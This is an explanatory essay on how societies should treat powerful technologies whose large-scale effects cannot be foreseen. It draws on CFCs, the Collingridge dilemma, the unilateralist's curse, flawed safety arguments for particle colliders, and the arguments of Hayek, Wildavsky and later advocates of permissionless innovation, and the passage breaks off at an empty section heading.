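# Experimenting with Powerful Technologies When Their Large-Scale Effects Cannot Be Foreseen

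## What the question asks

New technologies often spread through whole societies before anyone can predict their effects. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a standard example. The refrigerants in use in the 1930s could poison people, burn or explode. CFCs did none of these things, so a team at General Motors under Thomas Midgley began producing them in bulk as a replacement that decade. Yearly output of the two main compounds rose from about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 to more than 800,000 in 1974, as Schummer recounts in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (2020). In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer, which shields life on land from ultraviolet radiation.

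According to the magazine Invention & Technology, Midgley and his colleague Albert Henne checked each candidate compound for flammability and toxicity. These were the known dangers of refrigerants. Nobody considered damage to the upper atmosphere, and a trial in a single kitchen would not have revealed it, because it resulted from the use of refrigerators and spray cans around the world. A technology's large-scale effects are those that appear only when it is widely used. They include changes in markets, institutions and habits as well as in ecosystems.

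What should a society do with a powerful new technology when nobody can foresee its large-scale effects? Some people see this ignorance as a reason to hold back, while others think that trying the technology is the only way to learn its effects. This old dispute now extends to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In everyday speech, "uncertainty" covers several states of knowledge that call for different responses. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of hazard case studies, distinguishes these states and gives dates for each.

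Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Asbestos has been a case of risk since 1965, because it causes respiratory disease and cancer with known probabilities. Under uncertainty, people know what might happen but not how likely it is. From 1969, regulators knew that antibiotics in animal feed might lead to resistance to those drugs in humans, but they didn't know the probability. Under ignorance, there are possible outcomes that nobody has thought of. The agency's example is CFCs before 1974.

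The agency classifies the link between asbestos and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs, as ignorance before 1959 and as risk from 1965. The labels therefore describe what people knew at a given time rather than fixed properties of a substance.

A little arithmetic shows why the difference matters. The usual way to judge a hazard is to multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability and add up the results:

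expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Under risk, every term in the sum has a known value. Under uncertainty, the probabilities p are unknown but the harms h are known, so an analyst can still compare worst cases. Under ignorance, some terms are missing from the sum, and nobody knows how many or how large they are. A low total may then mean that the technology is safe, or only that serious harms were left out. In 1935, the sum for CFCs would have been reassuringly low because nobody knew that they damage the ozone layer.

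### What "experiment" can name

People on all sides of the dispute talk of experimenting with technology, and they do not always mean the same activity.

In laboratory research, a scientist works on a sample, an animal or a prototype in a closed setting and can stop at will. This setting helps contain hazards, though some, such as dangerous pathogens, do get out. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that societies have managed the risks of research more effectively, and with less quarrelling, than many risks of deployed technology.

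A bounded trial exposes a limited number of people for a limited time. In medicine, where such trials are most developed, researchers tell participants the risks and how much is still unknown. Participants agree to take part and may withdraw, and the researchers can halt the trial if it does too much harm. Researchers also compare people who receive the treatment with a control group of similar people who do not, so that they can attribute a difference between the groups to the treatment.

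A technology can also be released to a whole society, as when a product goes on sale or a government builds a project, and people live with the result without having enrolled in a trial. The teaching text *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* acknowledges that developers often cannot inform everyone exposed because they do not know who will be affected, and it describes such technologies as "tested on society".

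Once a technology has been released to everyone, no unaffected group remains for comparison. Schummer writes that when the British scientist James Lovelock sailed towards Antarctica in 1971, he found CFCs in the air along the whole route, far from the northern countries that made them. There was no unaffected atmosphere to compare. With other technologies, analysts can sometimes compare countries that adopted them early with those that adopted them late, but those countries also differ in other ways, and effects spread across borders.

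People also cannot withdraw from a technology's large-scale effects as a patient can withdraw from a drug trial. When refrigerants damage the ozone layer, they affect even people who have never owned a refrigerator. Social technologies pose a milder form of the same problem. Someone who refuses a smartphone still lives in a society whose banks and employers assume that everybody carries one. Release can thus expose people to a technology's effects as a trial would, while teaching much less. To learn from a release, somebody has to watch for effects and find something to compare them with, and selling the technology does not ensure that anyone will do either.

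### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his argument. People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have them and are able to change the technology. Collingridge thought that at least one of these conditions usually fails. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but too little is known about its effects to justify changing it. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

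His example was the car. In 1908 engineers and governments could easily have changed its design or use, but nobody could have anticipated the scale of the air pollution that followed, the problems with leaded petrol, or how cars would change social life. By 1980 everyone could see these effects, but they were very hard to change.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that an early technology is still changing, and that its effects become evident only as firms deploy it, scale it up, and people and institutions adjust their behaviour around it. The evidence that would justify control therefore comes largely from the use that control is meant to govern, so the information half of the dilemma is due to more than a lack of effort. Collingridge himself wrote that a technology's future development depends on "a whole bundle of unknown factors" (quoted from his book in Liebert and Schmidt's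 2010 paper, *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*). He claims that too little is known early on to *warrant* control, which is weaker than claiming that nothing is known. Somebody in 1908 might well have guessed that a city full of engines would have bad air, but whether such a guess is enough to act on depends on how much proof a society demands.

The control half rests on what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which other things develop around a technology until changing it means changing them as well. Several processes contribute to entrenchment.

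Investment is the most visible reason a technology becomes hard to change. A firm that has built a plant wants to run it for its full life. Genus and Stirling list the features that Collingridge took as signs of trouble: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and reliance on specialised infrastructure. These can make a system cheap to run but very expensive to correct if it turns out to be a mistake.

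Users also come to depend on the technology, and their dependence reinforces itself. The economist Brian Arthur described four kinds of increasing returns that can lock a technology in: scale, learning, adaptation and network effects (Pearson, 2016). Larger output lowers the cost of each unit, and makers improve with practice. Buyers and suppliers adapt their plans to what is already common. Each new user of a telephone or payment system makes it more useful to the rest. A rival that might have been better then starts at a disadvantage.

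Complementary systems develop around a technology. Cars, for example, come with filling stations, repair shops, road networks and suburbs designed for drivers, so a major change to cars affects all of these. Croy treats this growing interdependence as central to Collingridge's account.

Finally, organised interests resist changes to the technology. These are the companies, workers and officials whose income or standing depends on it, and they often know the most about it. Genus and Stirling add that the experts large organisations commission tend to be optimistic, and that competition can narrow the range of designs when every rival is racing to perfect the same one. Habits inside an organisation also matter. *Momentum*, an essay on the concept in technology studies, describes an electric power industry that kept using huge central generators although smaller-scale generation was proving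 efficient.

Collingridge also used electricity to show how these processes work together, in what he called the hedging circle. Planners fear a shortage, so they set their demand forecasts high and build large power stations to meet them. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more. The forecast then looks correct, and the planners build again. They never fairly compare building with cheaper options, such as using less energy, because the only mistake they consider is failing to meet the demand they forecast.

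Croy restates the dilemma as a formal argument and finds its first premise weak. The premise is that a technology is either so new that nobody knows what to change or so old that change is barely feasible, but many technologies lie in between. The electric car of 1990 was new in one sense, yet engineers could forecast its consequences far better than anyone could forecast those of the car in 1908. Liebert and Schmidt remark that Collingridge is not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late". *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that experience has refuted the starkest version of the dilemma, because new machines often do damage through familiar mechanisms, such as the gases that combustion gives off, and governments have repeatedly let pollution grow and then brought it under control. The article adds that this works only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible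 change in the meantime.

The dilemma is best understood as a strong tendency that varies by case. It is strongest where the mechanism of harm is new and where the technology quickly becomes entrenched. Collingridge did not regard it as hopeless, and recommended making decisions that are easy to correct.

### Default rules and the two errors

Someone has to decide how to treat a powerful technology before the evidence about its effects is complete, and doing nothing is also a decision. A default rule determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, and therefore who bears the burden of proof. If the default is to permit the technology, objectors have to show that it is harmful, whereas if the default is to restrict it, the innovator has to show that it is safe.

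Most societies use both defaults. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* points out that a company with a new cancer drug would face about a decade of trials before selling it. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007 without anything similar, although nobody could predict the phone's social effects.

A default rule also needs a standard of proof. The European Environment Agency describes standards ranging from "reasonable grounds for concern" to the criminal law's "beyond reasonable doubt", and treats the choice between them as political because it changes who bears the harm if the decision turns out wrong. In practice the standard can be demanding. The agency notes that policymakers often respond to an early warning only after someone has estimated the cost of inaction, and nobody can produce that estimate under ignorance.

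A regulator can err by restricting something safe (a false alarm) or by permitting something harmful (a missed harm). Given the same evidence, a stricter rule reduces missed harms but increases false alarms, so reducing both requires better evidence.

Suppose, as a simple illustration, that a missed harm would cost *H*, a false alarm would cost *B* (the benefits forgone), and the probability that the technology is harmful is *p*. Restriction has the lower expected cost when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which comes to

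*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If the two errors are equally bad, restriction makes sense once harm is more likely than not. If a missed harm would be nine times as bad as the other error, the break-even point falls to a one-in-ten chance of harm. Two people can therefore agree on all the evidence and still want opposite rules because they weigh the errors differently. The formula is harder to apply under uncertainty, where there is no agreed *p*, and under ignorance, where there is no reliable *H* either.

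The errors differ in how visible they are, which distorts the argument in both directions. The European Environment Agency observes that the costs of preventive action are usually tangible, immediate and easy to assign to someone, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer, more widely spread and later. This difference favours permission, but it holds for the costs that a rule imposes on existing businesses. A missed harm tends to come to light eventually, whereas people who would have gained from a product that never appeared have no way of knowing it, and a restriction may prevent the use that would have shown it to be unnecessary.

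### What "unconstrained" can mean

Experimentation is unconstrained here when no outside party requires the developer to have approval before release, staging (release in steps), monitoring, or a stopping rule that sets in advance when the release must end. A company that voluntarily stages its own launch is still unconstrained, since it can drop the plan whenever it likes.

The word covers a range of arrangements, and much of the argument about it is confused because the parties have different ones in mind. At one extreme there are no rules, and a developer is not liable even for fraud. A less extreme version keeps the general law, so courts punish fraud and enforce contracts, but it does not compensate bystanders whom a technology harms by accident. In a third, milder version, anyone may release a technology without permission, and the legislature passes specific rules once harm is discovered.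 The mildest version also requires no prior approval, but it makes the developer liable for all the harm the technology causes, including harm that nobody foresaw.

Full liability pressures developers to consider, before launching anything, what they might have to pay for the harm it causes. The strength of that pressure depends on whether injured people can trace the harm to its source and whether the developer can still pay when they do. A person can consistently find the lawless version absurd and defend the liability version, so an objection that defeats the first may not defeat the second.

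### Four positions

Some critics argue that the people who release and approve new technologies claim to understand far more than they do, and that societies should be more cautious as a result.

Advocates of open experimentation hold that societies learn mainly by trying things because foresight is so poor. They conclude that innovators should be free to try things without asking permission first.

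Defenders of precaution hold that a serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved it.

Supporters of conditional experimentation would let a society try a technology whose effects it cannot foresee, provided that the trial proceeds in stages, is monitored, can be stopped, and is acceptable to the people exposed to it.

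## The argument that societies act on confidence they have not earned

The critics of unearned confidence include sociologists, farmers and philosophers, and few of them set out their case step by step. As a formal argument it looks like this:

1. Anyone who releases a technology to a whole society acts on the belief that its large-scale effects will be acceptable.
2. Nobody has good grounds for that belief, because nobody can foresee those effects.
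3. It is wrong to act on a belief without good grounds when other people will bear the cost if the belief is false.
4. Releasing such technologies is therefore unjustified.

No single author defends the whole argument. Wendell Berry, an American farmer and essayist, claims that people act on a belief in their own foresight. Most of the writing supports the claim that this belief lacks good grounds, using material that ranges from a sociologist's list of causes to two results in probability. The moral premise gets the least attention. Berry and the policy scholar Sheila Jasanoff come close to it, but neither states it as a general principle.

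### Why people fail to foresee

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of why actions have unforeseen consequences in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). One cause is ignorance, which people often cannot overcome before they have to act because finding out takes time and effort. Another is error, such as assuming that a method that worked before will work in a new situation. A third is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which a person wants the intended result so badly that he never considers the action's other possible effects.

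People may also act because their values require it, regardless of the consequences. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, whose followers worked hard and spent little, which made them rich and so undermined their austerity. A public prediction can also change the behaviour it describes. Merton thought that Marx's prediction of growing misery for the masses had encouraged workers to organise, and that this had slowed the trend.

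Some of these causes are more blameworthy than others. Midgley and Henne tested refrigerants only for flammability and toxicity because they were trying to solve the problem in front of them, which fits the immediacy of interest. But they also lacked the atmospheric chemistry needed to know what else to test for, and it is hard to blame them for that. Merton also warned against treating unforeseen consequences as always bad. His paper therefore supports the claim that people rarely foresee everything they bring about, but it does not settle whether they will regret the results.

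### Berry and Jackson on ignorance

Berry went further and asked how people should act if ignorance is their normal condition. The Land Report (2005) prints part of a letter he wrote in 1982 to Wes Jackson, a plant geneticist and co-founder of the Land Institute, an agricultural research centre in Kansas. Berry wrote that under modern science people are supposed to act on knowledge, and that they have assumed their knowledge is ample because its effects are so large. He preferred an older programme, to "act on the basis of ignorance." This still requires people to know some things, including that failure is possible and that they should not risk everything on the first chance.

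Twenty-two years later, the letter led to a conference on what Jackson called an "ignorance-based worldview". There Berry criticized the assumption that humans know enough, or can learn enough in time, to foresee and prevent any bad consequences. Jackson asked scientists to remember that they are "billions of times more ignorant than knowledgeable". He wanted them to ask, before starting a venture, how many people it would involve and whether they would be able to back out.

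Jackson's best example is a forest in the Alps that the ecologist Aldo Leopold described. Foresters have harvested one part of it selectively since the 1600s, and it still grows some of the finest oak in the world. In the same century, somebody clear-cut an adjoining part that had the same kind of timber. Despite intensive care, that part now produces mediocre pine, and a single oak from the other side can sell for more than an acre of it. Foresters blame the loss of fungi, bacteria and small animals in the soil. They arrived at this explanation long after the event, and this is only one forest. Still, the neighbouring stand provides a comparison that most large releases of technology lack.

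Berry thinks that no amount of research will end this condition. "Our ignorance ultimately is irremediable," he writes in a passage that The Marginalian (2015) reprints. If he is right, waiting for full knowledge would mean waiting forever, which may be why he talks about scale far more than about delay. He comes closest to the moral premise when he says that people show "arrogant ignorance" by working on too large a scale and so putting too much at risk (quoted in Cook, 2011, *Arrogant ignorance*).

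The phrase "billions of times more ignorant" measures the wrong thing, if it measures anything, because what matters is ignorance about the effects of the particular action. A builder can be ignorant of nearly everything in the universe and still know that a bridge will hold. Schmidt (2015), a structural engineer, writes in *The Virtues of Ignorance* that engineers learn to take their ignorance into account and do so routinely, though they usually call it uncertainty. The difference between the two words matters more than he allows. An engineer who is unsure how heavy a load will be can make the beam thicker, but making it thicker won't prevent a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

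### Jasanoff's "technologies of hubris"

Berry and Jackson mostly blame an attitude, while Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, blames methods whose faults would matter even if everyone using them were modest. Governments rely on risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and computer modelling to manage highly uncertain areas, partly to reassure the public. She calls these predictive methods "technologies of hubris" and finds three faults in them.

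The first problem is that analysts study what they can define and measure, so well-defined, short-term risks get more attention than vague, long-term ones. Their technical skill and rigor in analyzing some risks then give the false impression that they have covered all of them.

Predictive methods also pre-empt political debate. Experts make value judgements when they decide what to count and what to leave out, but the result looks like a technical finding. People who object in other terms struggle to be heard.

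Finally, analysts find it hard to take account of challenges from outside their own assumptions. Jasanoff writes that toxicologists have greatly refined their tests while still assuming that people are exposed to one chemical at a time. After a leak at a US-designed plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the chemical industry improved its internal accounting and its communication about risk, but it developed no new way to assess what happens when a company moves a technology into a very different industrial culture.

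Her evidence is a set of examples, mostly failures, and she does not count the times the same methods worked. How often forecasters get large-scale effects right is a separate question that can be measured. But her account explains how confidence can grow faster than knowledge. Each improvement in the analysis of known risks makes the whole assessment look better, including the part nobody has examined.

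Her point about political debate also bears on the moral premise, because the people who may suffer have no say in what the experts count. For any project that will alter society, she wants governments to ask what its purpose is, who will be hurt, who benefits, and how anyone can know. She intends these questions to complement prediction rather than replace it.

### The unilateralist's curse

The overconfident parties discussed so far were hasty, proud or badly equipped. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a group can act with too much confidence even when every member is careful and cares only about the common good.

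In their model, *N* agents each consider a project that any one of them could carry out alone. The project has a true value that nobody knows. Each agent makes an estimate, which equals the true value plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and lean neither way. If a harmful project looks beneficial to any given agent with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

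*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Agents then approve the project only if they overrate it by more than one standard deviation, which happens with probability 0.16. The probability that at least one approves it is 0.58 with five agents and 0.82 with ten. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

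Their clearest historical case is Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia by the middle of the nineteenth century. Austin did so in 1859, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm", and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that requiring everybody to agree before anyone acts creates the reverse problem, because the most pessimistic member can block a good project. The figures below compare decision rules using the model with five agents, a harmful project worth −1 and a beneficial one worth +1.

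| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Beneficial project fails to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one agent may act | 0.58 | 0.0001 |
| A majority decides | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| All must agree | 0.0001 | 0.58 |

Bostrom and colleagues favour a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should hold back enough to cancel the bias. They might defer to existing laws, hold a vote, or each demand a more favourable estimate before acting. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources) until they had discussed its safety together. The suspension lasted until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

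Bostrom and colleagues say it is far from clear that such a principle would have served people well in the past, because much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay posted on an internet forum, treats this concession as evidence against their position. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember, and that people in past ages may have deferred so much to authority that a bias towards acting alone did some good. Nobody in this exchange has counted the cases, so the question remains open.

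A more serious limitation is that the result assumes errors are independent. If ten firms use the same data and overlook the same risk, they are closer to one agent than to ten, and a vote among them will not catch the mistake. A committee of chemists in 1935 would surely have voted for CFCs. The curse explains unearned confidence when most of a group would have judged correctly but a member who judged wrongly acted, as may have happened with the rabbits, but it explains little when everyone shares the same ignorance.

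### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Shared error is the subject of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. Suppose that a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, its authors have calculated the probability of the catastrophe *if their argument is sound*. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

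P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose the report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times what the report claims.

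The true flaw rate may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

Experts can be wrong even when the stakes are high. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American weapons designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout irradiated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.

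Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists put the probability below two in a billion per year, partly because natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Moon or the stars. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the calculation, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere.

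The collider's safety case did contain a mistake, because it ignored a selection effect. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original. A flawed argument for safety is not evidence of danger. The danger depends on how likely a catastrophe is if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest number to estimate.

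More uncertainty could in principle lower a probability as well as raise it, but Ord and colleagues reply that when a claimed risk is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They also apply their method to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

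It is still possible to establish that a risk is very low. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example drops back to about two in a billion. Physicists used layered arguments of this kind for the Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster, but however good the physics, no human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that low.

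The result applies most directly when someone has calculated a tiny probability, which nobody does for most technologies. CFCs raised an informal version of the same problem in 1935, since nobody asked how likely it was that the chemists had missed a danger.

### Does acting require confidence?

The first premise is weaker than it looks. A farmer who sows a new variety doesn't have to believe the harvest will be good, only that the odds justify the cost of the seed. People who release a technology can admit that they don't know what it will do and still think releasing it is a favourable bet. *Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)*, which compares the risks of AI with those of the space shuttle *Challenger*, defends using rough, contested probabilities whenever a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options.

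A critic can accept this and argue instead that whoever releases a technology acts on the belief that it is a good *bet*, and that nobody has good grounds for that belief. But the failure to foresee effects is no longer enough to make the case, because unknown benefits are missing from the calculation as well as unknown harms, and Merton gave no reason to think that the harms are larger.

The critic needs some further fact that makes the harms weigh more to show that the bet is bad or that nobody can judge it. Jackson's question about backing out suggests one such fact, that the bet may be impossible to leave. Someone who can leave after a small loss needs much less confidence to take a bet than someone who cannot leave at all.

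The moral premise also needs revising. A landlord who lets a flat without checking the boiler wrongs his tenants even if the boiler turns out to be fine, because he could have checked and the danger was theirs. But often nobody could have checked a technology's large-scale effects beforehand. The complaint must then be that people were exposed to a danger without being asked, and they could make the same complaint about a risk whose probability was known exactly. The premise therefore combines two separate wrongs, carelessness about evidence and imposing risks on others, and neither requires ignorance. It also matters that the people exposed often benefit. Families who bought safer refrigerators cooled by CFCs bore some of the risk but also benefited considerably.

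### Does it prove too much?

Merton was writing about purposive action in general. Governments cannot foresee all the effects of a new school system, a vaccination campaign or a tax, so if it were wrong to take any large action with unforeseen effects, these would be wrong too. Restrictions on technology would be wrong for the same reason, as advocates of open experimentation point out.

Ord and colleagues address a small version of this objection, which is that their method would seem to forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so will not destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil could cause such a disaster, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end in one, and the two risks cancel out.

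This answer works for pencils, but it creates a problem for the critics, because in 1935 nobody knew of a mechanism by which CFCs could harm the atmosphere. If critics must name a mechanism first, their argument no longer covers the cases of true ignorance that made it attractive.

A middle way is to look for features that make unknown harm more likely or harder to undo, without trying to predict the harm itself. Chemists knew that CFCs were unusually stable, since that was part of their appeal. They could have inferred that any CFCs released would last a long time, and that large-scale production would put a great deal of them into the air. Jackson's questions about scale and exits work in the same way. They would rarely stop a product like the pencil and might have prompted some thought about refrigerants, but it is unclear how many harmless products they would also have delayed.

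### From doubt to a rule for action

Suppose a technology's makers put its risk at one in a billion, but its critics are right that it is one in a million. Ord and colleagues say the difference does not deserve further analysis if the harm is a house fire. But if the harm is a billion deaths, a one-in-a-million risk amounts to an expected loss of a thousand lives. The same correction leads to different decisions because the decision also depends on the stakes and on how much risk people will accept.

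*Probing the Improbable* applies this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider. It supposes, purely for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must then stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. These figures depend on the limit of 1,000 deaths, which probability theory cannot supply. The paper calls for more analysis, including by people from outside physics, but does not conclude that the collider should stay off.

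The critics have given reasons to distrust very low estimates of *p* in the break-even rule, *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*). They have said much less about *B*, the benefits lost by restricting something safe, or *H*, the damage done by allowing something harmful.

That helps to explain why people who agree on the problem propose such different remedies. Berry wants work on a smaller scale, Jasanoff wants public deliberation, and Bostrom and colleagues want people to defer to the group. The Texas Observer's *Technological Fundamentalism*, an essay that applies Jackson's idea to technology in general, goes furthest, concluding that it is "sensible to assume the worst" about the replacements for CFCs because no one can predict what they will do. Not knowing what will happen is no reason to expect the worst outcome over any other, so this conclusion needs a separate argument for favouring the gloomier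 forecast, such as the one the philosopher Hans Jonas gave.

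## The case for open experimentation

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that because nobody knows enough to choose for everyone, people should be free to try things that no authority has approved. Wendell Berry held nearly the same belief, that human ignorance has no cure, but he concluded that people should work on a smaller scale.

### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

Hayek argues in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that the case for freedom rests mainly on everyone's ignorance of what their welfare depends on. If some people knew everything, including what everyone will want in the future, they could work out the best arrangement themselves, and there would be little reason to leave anyone else free.

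The knowledge that a society uses exists only in separate minds. A cook knows which supplier is reliable and a mechanic knows which part wears out first, and much of what they know is habit or skill that they could not write down for a planner. A planner also cannot identify in advance who will find a better way of doing something, since that depends on an unpredictable mix of knowledge, ability and circumstance. Hayek would therefore let many people act independently on what they know. Some succeed, and others use prices and reputations to judge whom to imitate.

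If a society limits freedom to the uses it expects to be good, it will never get the benefits that nobody foresaw. Hayek thinks voting doesn't solve this problem, because majorities can agree only on what people have already tried and discussed. He suggests that a freedom used by one person in a million may do more for the majority than any freedom that everyone uses.

Hayek also rejects the compromise of leaving research free while controlling what people do with it. He says that new ideas come from people doing things in new circumstances, and that discussion is only the last stage.

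Hayek admits "the possibility of serious failure or relapse even for the majority" and claims only a high probability that open experimentation will bring a net gain. That claim is about the combined result of many trials, so it holds only if no single loss is large enough to outweigh the gains from the rest. He gives no reason to think that losses will always stay that small.

Hayek's argument is strongest when someone other than the planner has the relevant knowledge. In 1935 nobody knew that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, so there was no such knowledge for a market to draw out. Hayek could answer that free experimentation also produces new knowledge, but it was atmospheric chemists, not buyers of refrigerators, who discovered the damage from CFCs.

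### Wildavsky on how things become safe

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, answered those who put safety before progress by arguing that safety also comes from trial and error. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the magazine American Scientist, he wrote that the breakdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania had not refuted his earlier article, "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All".

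He wrote that first models are rarely reliable and that their makers remove the faults as they gain experience. If a society forbids any trial without a guarantee against error, it will have fewer mistakes to learn from and more faults will remain. The steam engine would never have met that requirement. Proving that no harm will occur is also extremely expensive, because the innovator has to rule out one hypothetical danger after another.

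Wildavsky developed the idea in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988), which opens with a contrast between "trial and error, and trial without error" (quoted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*). Trial without error corresponds to a strategy of anticipation, in which a central authority tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage. Trial and error corresponds to a strategy of resilience, the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers after they appear.

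Wildavsky argues that guarding against every conceivable danger is so expensive that small producers drop out, leaving a few large organisations that all respond to trouble in the same way. Accidents become rarer, but an unexpected one is more likely to be a catastrophe, partly because the society has spent on prevention what it would have needed for recovery. In energy policy, he recommended a variety of sources, since solar power might fail if the climate changed, and nuclear power could then fill the gap.

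Wildavsky wanted a balance between the two strategies. He wrote that relying on resilience alone would overload a society's ability to respond, so society should still guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils. He said he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the energy industry. According to the publisher's summary of his 1988 book, he also agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

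His case against prior approval is strong when nobody can foresee a technology's dangers, because an approval body can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of. A regulator in the 1930s would presumably have run the same tests on CFCs as Midgley and Henne did and then approved them, so prior approval would have added delay without preventing the harm.

Another of his arguments is weaker when some dangers are unknown. He objected to people who carry out a risk assessment and then add "let's be conservative", because the assessment already weights each outcome by how bad it is, so the extra caution counts the same dangers twice. This is right if the assessment is complete, but adding a margin for dangers that nobody has thought of is not double counting.

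### What later advocates ask for

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, turned these ideas into a default rule. *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016) proposes that governments generally permit experiments with new technologies and deal with problems later, unless someone makes a compelling case that an experiment will bring serious harm. Thierer says that this is "not an absolutist position", and the restrictions he considers justified include those on uranium and bazookas.

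Thierer thinks precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He calls this an "anti-catastrophe principle". He also wants a cost-benefit analysis before any restriction and accepts that human cloning and genetic experiments call for more prudence than most technologies.

These tests suit weapons, whose effects everybody understands, but not unforeseen harms, because nobody can show that a harm is highly probable before anyone has thought of it. The requirement that harm be immediate causes trouble even after a warning. Molina and Rowland's 1974 prediction about CFCs described a gradual process, which a strict reader of Thierer's list could have used as a reason to wait. In a later book, excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), Thierer would let innovators proceed unless "we can agree" on a compelling reason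 to stop them. If that means general agreement, a single optimist could block a restriction, just as a single pessimist can block a project when everyone has to consent to it.

The philosopher Max More proposed the "proactionary principle" as an alternative to the precautionary one. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) puts the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions. Under the principle, decision-makers should compare all reasonable options (including doing nothing), consult the people affected, and count the opportunities lost by restricting a technology. They may consider a restriction only if the possible harm is both significantly probable and severe, and the restriction must be proportionate. They should also set a date for reviewing the decision.

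More's priorities conflict when a harm is slow and lasting. He ranks immediate threats above distant ones, more certain threats above less certain ones, and irreversible or persistent effects above temporary ones. In 1974 the first two rankings would have counted against action on CFCs and the third in favour of it. *The Proactionary Principle* gives only one method for settling such a conflict, which is to choose the measure with the highest expected value.

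The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) goes further than either of them in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which states no exceptions. He calls the precautionary principle an enemy and "deeply immoral", and lists "risk management" and "tech ethics" among the names of a campaign against technology. He claims that slowing AI will cause deaths. He cites Hayek on the limits of central planning, and says that he and his allies want to test ideas empirically and are not utopians.

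Much of the case for open experimentation depends on the belief that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology has caused. If that were true, no mistake would be final and there would be little reason to restrict anything in advance. Andreessen supports this belief with a list of successes, such as vaccines and the Green Revolution. These successes show that technology has solved many problems, but they do not show whether it can solve all of them in time. He also relies on market discipline, in which a seller who loses buyers either learns or goes out of business. But buyers have much less reason to avoid a product that harms other people.

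### The symmetry objection

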